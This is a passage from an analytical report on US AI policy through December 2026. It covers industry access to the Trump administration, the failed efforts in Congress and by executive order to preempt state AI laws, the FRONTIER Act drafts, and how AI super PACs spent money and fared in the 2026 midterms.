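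The accord also complicates the usual account that tech executives use political access to remove oversight, because Zuckerberg used his to propose audits and risk reviews. He may have been worried about the technology, or he may have preferred commitments he could write himself to a law he could not, and either motive would lead to the same voluntary text.

Access and money are hard to separate for some of these people. Sacks raised millions for Trump before he received a White House post, and Musk entered the administration after spending more on the election than anyone else. Their fundraising and spending may not have bought anything specific, but may still have put them in a position to be heard later.

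But access does not explain the general direction of policy well. Sacks had access to Trump in both 2025 and 2026, but the government started testing more models and restricting their release only in the second year. Mythos had changed what officials feared, and Wiles and Bessent had more regular access to the president than any executive. In November 2026, Trump's aides found it useful to keep some executives at a distance. Three days after the midterm elections, Rowe (2026) reported in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* that the White House had called off the event as sweeping Democratic victories changed the political landscape.

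## Whether industry got Congress to override state AI laws

By December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws, although the AI industry's allies there began trying in May 2025. Such a law needs a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate, so it is harder to win than one president's support. Much of the industry asked for it openly, which makes it the clearest test of what AI companies can get from Congress.

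### What companies wanted to override

Since Congress set no rules for AI developers, state legislatures wrote their own. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025 and 131 that became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A company that sells the same model in every state has to check all of those laws.

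Trevor Wagener, chief economist at the trade group CCIA, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from companies adopting AI faster, so nearly all of the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate does not measure companies' cost of complying with state laws.

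Two of the disputed laws apply to frontier developers. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them 72 hours to report an incident. According to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026), the act also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and lets the New York attorney general sue developers.

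A developer covered by both laws must meet two deadlines and deal with two sets of officials. That is a nuisance, but the company can meet both deadlines by following the shorter one, and neither state requires permission to release a model. Hochul had also insisted on changes that brought New York's bill closer to California's. The "patchwork" complaint is therefore weak when applied to these two laws, though it is stronger for a small firm that has to keep track of 131 new laws.

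Companies also had to consider future state laws. A state that requires disclosure this year can require independent tests or impose liability for accidents next year, and a large state's rules tend to become national practice. A federal statute could prevent all fifty states from passing such laws.

### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt to override state AI laws offered the states nothing in exchange. In mid-May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* reproduces the wording. "Automated decision systems" can include ordinary software that ranks job applicants or tenants, so the clause reached far beyond frontier models.

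Republicans put it in their budget bill, which the House passed on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known about the clause and would otherwise have voted against the bill, which would have been enough to defeat it.

A budget bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate under a procedure called reconciliation. But everything in it must mainly concern federal money, and a ban on enforcing state AI laws does not. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition for funding. The text of 5 June tied it to a federal programme that pays for broadband connections, according to *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* by Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat.

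Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* reports that the Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, asked the committee to make clear that states risked losing only $500 million in new money for AI infrastructure. Split equally, that is $10 million a state. California could easily have given up that much to keep its laws, so the change that made the clause fit the budget rules also weakened it. Opponents still feared that states might lose older broadband money too.

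Opponents of the clause came from both parties. Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress in May. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* describes a letter signed by 260 state legislators, 130 of them Republicans. Late in June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop the clause. California House Democrats objected that it would stop their state from enforcing its own AI laws. Child-safety groups, musicians and risk advocates also campaigned against it, and Anthropic, unlike much of the industry, opposed it. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) describes a rare alliance between Democrats and hardline Republicans.

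Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, decided the matter. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But the exemption applied only if a law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics expected companies to argue in court that nearly every law imposed such a burden. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, saying it could still let large technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives.

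In the early hours of 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz himself voted with the majority, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against.

The margin, which opponents of preemption often cite, exaggerates their strength. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could remove the clause by voting with all the Democrats. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support and the clause was going to fail, its remaining supporters gained nothing by voting for it. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the moratorium, argued that the clause failed because of how Cruz had to write it to fit the budget rules, and warned that many senators would support a ban in another form.

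That explanation does not account for Blackburn's objection, which was about the laws that states would be unable to enforce. But the budget rules may have indirectly contributed to her opposition. They kept Cruz from adding national protections for children and performers, which she had said Congress should pass before it blocked state laws.

Risk advocates helped build the opposition, but Blackburn did not cite catastrophic risk as the reason for her decision. The letters from state officials probably made it easier for Republicans to vote against a measure their party's leaders and donors wanted, because so many Republicans had signed them, though nobody has shown that any one letter changed a senator's vote.

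### The defence bill and the December order

Cruz tried again in September 2025 with a plan for "light-touch" federal regulation that could override state laws, as Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) reports. He released it with a draft bill to create a regulatory "sandbox", which would let AI companies ask officials to suspend federal rules that hindered them.

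Two months later, Republicans were again looking for a bill to which they could attach preemption, Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House leaders considered using the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and members dislike voting against. Trump publicly supported the idea. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Weaver and Cease quote their warning about risks to "the most vulnerable among us, our children" in *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*.

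The leaders left preemption out of the final bill in December. Neither chamber held a recorded vote on it, so it is impossible to say how close it came to passing.

The White House had meanwhile drafted an executive order against state AI laws. It had reportedly put the draft on hold by 24 November 2025 (Faegre Drinker, *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws; Senate Hearing on AI*, published that day). Trump signed it as Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, after an attempt to override state AI laws through the defence bill had failed.

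An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department must first identify a law and refer it to the Justice Department's new task force. The task force then has to sue and persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. Companies must obey the state law until the task force wins.

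The administration carried out the order unevenly. The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026 in a Justice Department memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The Commerce Department missed its 11 March deadline to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In April the Justice Department joined a suit by Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, and the state replaced that law before any court ruled.

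That case does little to show whether the order's main argument would succeed. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out that the Justice Department did not mention the new group in its announcement. The department also did not argue in its complaint that Colorado was burdening business in other states, which is the central objection to a "patchwork" of state laws.

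Trump also involved the Federal Trade Commission. On 1 July 2026 its two members voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Even a final version would be guidance, which judges do not have to follow.

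Trump's order makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for money left in the broadband programme after they have paid for new connections. This condition does not depend on a court victory. A legislature that wants the money may drop a bill, and nobody could count the laws that states did not pass for this reason.

States kept passing AI laws despite the condition. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later the same month. In May 2026 CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. Illinois also adopted a frontier-safety law.

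### The bipartisan bill

By 2026 supporters of preemption had begun to offer federal rules in exchange for it. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace state laws. Cruz was cautious about its chances of passing, saying that spring, "We'll see where the votes are in Congress," according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

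The most serious offer came from the House. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members from each party published a 269-page discussion draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would stop states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though states could still regulate how people use the models. In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and could pay up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules.

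Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. The draft would also have overridden a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content.

Risk advocates rejected the bargain, even though many of them had asked for binding federal rules. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and said the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought this did not justify blocking state laws.

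There is a reasonable case for the draft. A federal department can see classified intelligence and can apply one standard to every developer, wherever it is based. The three-year limit would also have forced Congress to revisit the issue. But several of the draft's main terms, including the $500 million threshold and the definition of a catastrophe, closely matched California's existing law. States would have given up the right to go further, partly in exchange for duties the largest companies already had.

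Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower preemption clause on 23 July. In November, Trahan proposed changing the clause's effect altogether. The table shows the three versions of the clause.

| Version | What states could not do | What states could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion draft, 4 June 2026 | Regulate the development of AI models, for three years | Regulate the use and deployment of models |
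| FRONTIER Act, 23 July 2026 | Put new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting | Apply general laws, regulate use, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases |
| Trahan's outline, 19 November 2026 | Keep laws in the bill's field that protect the public less than the federal rules | Keep or pass stricter laws |

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets of the July clause, even though the clause mentions only "new" duties and so might seem to spare laws already in force.

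The federal duties grew as the clause shrank. The July bill covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the general threshold in Biden's order, and adds duties as a company gets bigger:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- Developers with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must also follow a published safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year.
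- Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion must give a government-licensed outside verifier continuous access to their records.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing and go to court. No federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way.

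This procedure would give the government a power that neither Biden's order nor Trump's gave it, and would give developers published rules for how the government uses that power. Developers might have preferred this to the improvised restrictions of summer 2026, although officials could still use export controls for other security reasons.

Support widened a little. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, endorsed the July bill, and Trahan said in a statement on Capitol Releases that she had changed the text to address such criticism. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, released by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Democratic sponsor Suhas Subramanyam called the bill "not perfect" but stressed that Congress needed one that could pass. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, Carson's group, Americans for Responsible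 Innovation, still objected to preemption and complained that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. CCIA was not among the nine organisations Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

Under Trahan's November outline, the industry would not get most of what it wanted. The outline uses "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and states can have stricter laws. California and New York could keep any stricter rules they have, and other states could add more. Companies would have to follow the federal law and every stricter state law. Broadband Breakfast asks whether that would leave them with the same patchwork of state laws.

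The outline does not specify who would decide which of two laws is more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than 15 days, but a state law that required fewer audits and more public disclosure would be harder to judge. In the release that Targeted News Service carried, Trahan promised that the full text would come later.

She published the outline 16 days after Democrats won the House. The critics had not changed their arguments much since June, but she will need fewer Republican votes in the new Congress, so the election probably gave her more freedom to accept their arguments.

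### Congress in December 2026

In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no AI safety bill had enough support to advance. The House had referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September.

Several other proposals were competing with it. Senate majority leader John Thune was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but they had not released the details. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models, including for loss of control. In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring a "kill switch" for powerful models and letting the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

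Republican leaders were mostly unenthusiastic. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies "can self-police" and could slow down if they wanted to. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Bills that do not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers after the November elections, so they will decide which bills get a vote. Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is weak, but not in every case. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, had cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI.

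Democrats will be limited in what they can enact, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto what passes. He wants preemption with light federal rules, while many Democrats want strong federal rules without preemption. Unless one side gives way, state laws will stay in force and federal oversight will remain mostly voluntary.

### Lost votes and missing federal rules

The plainest reading of these events is that the industry's money failed to win preemption. For a year and a half, companies with very large lobbying budgets asked Congress to override state AI laws, while Leading the Future raised millions to elect candidates who supported doing so. The president and the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee backed the companies, but they still could not get preemption through a Republican Congress. The leading House proposal went from banning nearly all state AI laws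 to protecting the strictest ones.

However, state attorneys general and governors have power and voters of their own, and preemption directly threatened officials in both parties. It also divided Republicans, some of whom distrust technology companies or object to Washington overruling the states. The research in *Lobbying and Policy Change* suggests that a rich group would struggle against opponents like these.

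Critics of the industry argue that companies lost the votes on overriding state AI laws but still got the more important outcome, because Congress passed no binding rules for frontier developers. Trump then used an executive order to give companies some of what they could not get from Congress, including federal lawyers to challenge state laws and a financial penalty for states that pass them.

The second part of that account is largely right. Companies had asked for action against state laws, and Order 14365 followed within weeks of their latest defeat. But they got much less than they wanted. The order made it riskier for a state to regulate AI, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act remained law, and a later president could revoke the order.

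There is less evidence that the industry kept Congress from acting. To show it did, critics would need to identify a safety bill that had enough votes until lobbyists intervened, and the main safety bills never reached the floor. Trump and Johnson opposed federal limits for reasons they stated openly. Under Biden, Congress had also failed to regulate AI developers, even though companies were lobbying less and many officials favoured safety rules.

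Trying to override state laws may have made a federal law less likely. Obernolte and Trahan offered binding rules that many risk advocates and Democrats wanted, but they lost much of that support by including a clause that overrode state laws. The delay in passing a federal law suited companies that wanted no federal duties but hurt those that wanted a single national standard. As a result, in December 2026 the main safety duties in force for frontier developers were in the state laws that much of the industry had tried to override.

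## What AI money achieved in the 2026 elections

The super PAC network Leading the Future started in August 2025, weeks after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters of preemption had failed to persuade that Congress, and the network gave them a way to elect a friendlier one. Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. By election day in November 2026, AI super PACs had spent about $79 million on congressional races, but very little of it on the ones that decided party control of the House and Senate.

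### The donors and their committees

Four people gave nearly all of the money that Leading the Future's lead committee disclosed. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million in September 2025. The committee raised $75.1 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the technology writer Molly White's tracker of industry money.

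The network said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but NOTUS (2026) found only $50.3 million in the lead committee's filing for that period. Some of the difference was probably money that donors had promised but not yet paid, such as Andreessen's and Horowitz's second instalments. Some may have gone to Build American AI, the network's dark money group.

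Public First's main organisation, Public First Action, is also a dark money group. Two former members of Congress lead it: Brad Carson, the Democrat who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican. The group had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and more that summer, for a total of $40 million by August.

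Anthropic made its first gift to Public First Action on the condition that the nonprofit not use the money to influence federal elections. The nonprofit can spend it on educating the public about AI policy. The condition has limited effect, because a group with millions of dollars for public education can save its other money for elections.

By the end of September, Public First Action had passed $15.4 million to its super PAC for Democrats, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, and $7.9 million to the one for Republicans, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. If the nonprofit kept all of Anthropic's money out of elections, this total of more than $23 million came from people or companies it has not named. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* objected to the undisclosed funding when the sum was at least $5.5 million.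 The criticism is fair because Public First Action campaigns for transparency from AI companies.

Some donors gave directly to the super PACs, which made their names public. Transformer's *Public First* lists $1 million from Dario Amodei, nearly as much from the Anthropic researcher Peter Lofgren, and $250,000 from a Google DeepMind employee.

The table shows each committee's independent expenditures, the legal term for a super PAC's spending for or against candidates. The figures for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed, and those for Public First come from Transformer.

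| Network | Committee | Where it spends | Independent expenditures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Think Big | Democratic candidates and primaries | $18.7 million |
| Leading the Future | American Mission | Republican candidates | $16.3 million |
| Leading the Future | Building the Future | Candidates who favour data centres | $2.5 million |
| Public First | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Democratic candidates and primaries | $18.5 million |
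| Public First | Defending Our Values PAC | Republican candidates | $7.9 million |

### What the networks wanted, and what their advertisements said

Leading the Future looks for candidates who want one national AI framework that overrides state laws. Public First supports candidates who want stronger safeguards and would leave state laws in place until Congress passes an adequate federal law.

Leading the Future and Public First agree on more than their attacks on each other suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) points out that both accept some regulation and want protections for children online. Leading the Future says it supports New York's RAISE Act in its final form. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress dealt with the problems comprehensively. In Florida's race for governor,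 both networks backed the same Republican, Byron Donalds. Jenkins reports that Leading the Future pledged $5 million to help him, while Public First ran advertisements citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption, so one of them had presumably misjudged his position.

The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, has collected more than 175 advertisements funded by AI super PACs, and most do not discuss AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns for Bellingcat, an investigative outlet. In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, its sister committee, American Mission, promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The closest Gober's advertisement came to mentioning AI was a line about investing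 in technology to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

A super PAC has to win a race on the issues that matter to voters there, and AI was rarely one of them. The polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked 29th among 39 issues (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Mentioning AI could also backfire. Guardrails Alliance, a competing super PAC that favours tougher rules, paid for a survey of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had received help from an AI super PAC.

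The advertisements avoided AI policy, so the results are weak evidence of what voters think about it. For example, someone who chose Gober for his loyalty to Trump may not support preemption.

### Payments through Delaware companies

Leading the Future's filings also make it hard to find out who produced the advertisements. The Intercept found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the reported payments as $17.4 million from American Mission to Summit Ridge Media Group and $21.3 million from Think Big to Lantern Production Consultants.

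Super PACs must tell the Federal Election Commission whom they pay and for what. Each of these two reported that nearly all its spending, on everything from advertising to consulting, went to a single company. Both companies were registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

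The Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the commission on 5 May, which it describes in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026). The center argues in *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* that the law forbids using a shell company to hide the businesses that do the work. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. The commission had too few members to rule on complaints, so the question was still unresolved when Americans voted.

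The arrangement hides the network's suppliers but does not change what the network must disclose about its donors. A lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center suggested that some suppliers may not want anyone to know they work for the network.

### The model: Fairshake and cryptocurrency law

Leading the Future explicitly copied Fairshake, a super PAC network that cryptocurrency companies and investors used in the 2024 elections. The two share a strategist and, as Duong (2026) notes, a major donor, Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake built up a very large fund, spent it against candidates who wanted strict rules, and helped friendly candidates in both parties. Fortune (2024) reported that the crypto super PACs' advertisements in crucial races did not mention cryptocurrency.

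Fairshake's best-known target in 2024 was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that crypto super PACs spent $40.1 million on his race, out of about $133 million nationwide. Brown lost, and Fairshake claimed credit. It also spent about $10 million each to help Democrats Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego win Senate seats, which signaled to legislators that it could help or oppose candidates from either party.

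The crypto industry then made progress on legislation it favoured. On 18 July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. A broader bill on digital assets also advanced. But the industry had a sympathetic president and Republican majorities in both chambers, so it might have achieved this without defeating Brown.

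The threat was probably more useful in persuading Democrats, whose votes a bill usually needs to pass the Senate, but the spending on them is hard to interpret. In 2026 crypto super PACs spent about $1 million supporting each of three House Democrats in safe or likely seats who had voted for the industry's main bills. That looks like a reward for past votes, though it could also encourage other members to vote the same way.

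The method was less suited to AI. Few voters had opinions about stablecoins, whereas AI affects jobs, schools and electricity bills. The crypto industry also faced no rival super PAC with tens of millions of dollars. Carson told NOTUS in January 2026 that Leading the Future would fail because everyone has a view on AI and nobody could "co-opt a complacent public".

Fairshake's record got worse in 2026, when the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop Brown from returning to the Senate and he won.

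### The contest for New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, a New York State assemblyman and former computer engineer, was a main sponsor of the RAISE Act. He ran for the Manhattan congressional seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. The district was safely Democratic, so the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 would effectively decide the election. The race was one of the first two congressional races in which Leading the Future intervened.

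Before signing the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to agree to weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties. CNBC reports that Leading the Future supports that version but opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a tougher one. The network also complained about the super PACs supporting him. In The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, it called the claim that it opposed regulation "flat wrong".

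Published totals for the race differ by many millions of dollars, mostly because they count different groups.

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $27 million | All AI super PACs, for and against Bores | Rogelberg |
| $21.3 million | Leading the Future and Public First only, for and against Bores | The Intercept |
| Nearly $19 million | AI super PACs supporting Bores | Jenkins |
| $13 million | Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC, supporting Bores | Jenkins |
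| $8.2 million | Leading the Future's Think Big, opposing Bores | Citation Needed |

These figures are consistent, since $13 million for Bores and $8.2 million against him make up The Intercept's total, and other AI groups account for most of the rest. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports a figure of about $15 million for Public First, which is harder to reconcile with them. None of the totals includes the $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave to support another candidate, Micah Lasher.

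Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher, also a state assemblyman, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on children, jobs or the environment. He then promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

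Leading the Future defeated its target, but the district still elected a supporter of AI regulation. Public First's side spent more than twice as much but failed to elect its best-known champion. Rogelberg quotes Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, as saying that Public First wanted to show it could elect "a vocal AI regulation champion".

It is also unclear whether the $8.2 million caused Bores's defeat. Observers had expected Lasher to win. The attacks brought Bores national attention, and he said they raised the profile of AI as an issue. The money spent on his behalf was also a weakness, because it let Lasher suggest at a debate that Bores would be beholden to technology companies (Fortune, 2026). With large sums spent on both sides and no comparable contest without AI money, nobody can isolate the effect of the advertisements.

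### The primaries

Elsewhere, the networks' candidates nearly always won their primaries. By early July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won, two had not yet faced voters and one had lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. Its results in March were weaker. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported then that three of the group's Texas candidates faced runoffs and that Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina led by little more than 1,000 votes after $1.6 million of help.

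Leading the Future's one loss was in Illinois. Think Big spent $1.4 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013. Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1 million against him, and Donna Miller, a county commissioner, won the nomination.

*AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) describes mostly losses for the two industries. Most of those losses were in cryptocurrency. Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the Senate nomination, and nearly $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, who won a House nomination. Think Big spent $1.1 million on Melissa Bean in another Illinois district, and she appears to have won, based on CNBC's count.

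Spending on a primary can affect who holds a seat even if the seat is safe in November. Fox News reported that Leading the Future would spend $1.5 million on three Republican primaries in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, all in districts that reliably vote Republican. The winner of such a primary normally goes to Congress, so helping a newcomer win a close one could gain the group an ally for many years, while supporting an incumbent with no serious opponent doesn't change who holds the seat.

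### November's results

The often-quoted figure of $79 million across 68 seats covers independent expenditures in federal races over the whole election cycle, including primaries. It excludes spending on state elections, where AI companies had put in more than $20 million by August, most of it from Meta and Google. It also excludes the networks' overhead and much of what their nonprofits spend. As NOTUS explains, a nonprofit can criticise a candidate's record on AI in an "issue ad" without reporting it as election spending if the ad avoids phrases such as "vote against".

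Leading the Future and Public First account for about $64 million of the $79 million. Smaller groups spent the rest, including Guardrails Alliance, whose supporters include union members and AI safety researchers, and You Can Push Back, which the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds. White counts $50.2 million as benefiting Democrats and $28.8 million as benefiting Republicans. This split does not mean the industry favoured Democrats. The Manhattan primary alone accounted for $27 million, and the Democratic total appears to count the money spent against Bores as benefiting his Democratic rivals.

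The networks spent much more cautiously after the primaries. By late October, they had spent $50.7 million on the primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election and had just over $20 million left at the end.

Its main competitive race was for the Senate in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. Other counts range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, probably because they used filings from different dates. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname was clearly meant to use anger about data centres, but it is not evidence of how many votes that anger changed.

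Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives several examples. Public First spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques in an Alabama primary, but he lost the general election to the Democrat Shomari Figures. Alliance for a Better Future, a separate conservative AI group, backed losing Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas. In Colorado, by contrast, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel.

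Democrats did very well in 2026, and the swing towards them probably explains these results better than any super PAC's advertisements. Many Republicans without AI money also lost, and the national mood helped Public First's side in the Colorado race it won. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped Democrats in important races.

Voters also decided 41 local and state measures about data centres, and in 40 of them voted to oppose or restrict the centres. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that more than 30 localities in nine states voted for bans, moratoriums and other limits. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter. Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for large data centres seeking tax breaks.

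The margin is large, but measures like these are most likely to reach a ballot where residents are already organised against a project. They also concern land, power and taxes, so someone who votes against a nearby data centre may have no opinion on testing frontier models or overriding state laws. The results are strong evidence that new data centres had become unpopular in the places that voted, but weaker evidence of support for the policies Public First wanted.

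### Why win rates mislead

If a super PAC spends $100,000 on each of 19 candidates who are certain to win and $10 million on one who loses, it can truthfully report a 95% success rate, even though 84% of its money went to the losing candidate.

Fairshake's results in 2026 followed this pattern. A spokesman said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. For crypto and AI money in the primaries, White's *Election results* found a smaller gap between success by seats and success by dollars. The spending met its goal in 80 of 88 seats, but 28% of the dollars were on the losing side.

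The definition of a win is also a problem. Citation Needed's *Elections* typically counts the industry's goal as achieved if a candidate it supported won or one it opposed lost. By that rule, Leading the Future succeeded against Bores, even though the winner had co-sponsored his law.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. That is about $3 million if the percentage refers to the $59 million that the two main networks had spent by late October. Leading the Future had entered such races only to support Graham.

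White found that 72% of crypto and AI money went to competitive races. Her figure is much higher than Sledge's 5% because it includes cryptocurrency money, $64 million of which was spent in Ohio, and close primaries such as the one in Manhattan. Sledge's figure covers AI groups and counts only November contests, so the other 95% did not all go to safe winners. Over a third of the two networks' spending was on Bores alone.

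The two networks fought one expensive primary, helped many candidates who were likely to win anyway, and mostly stayed out of the races that decided control of Congress. Their win rates reflect how well they picked winners, which is much easier than making a candidate win.

### Failure or deterrence

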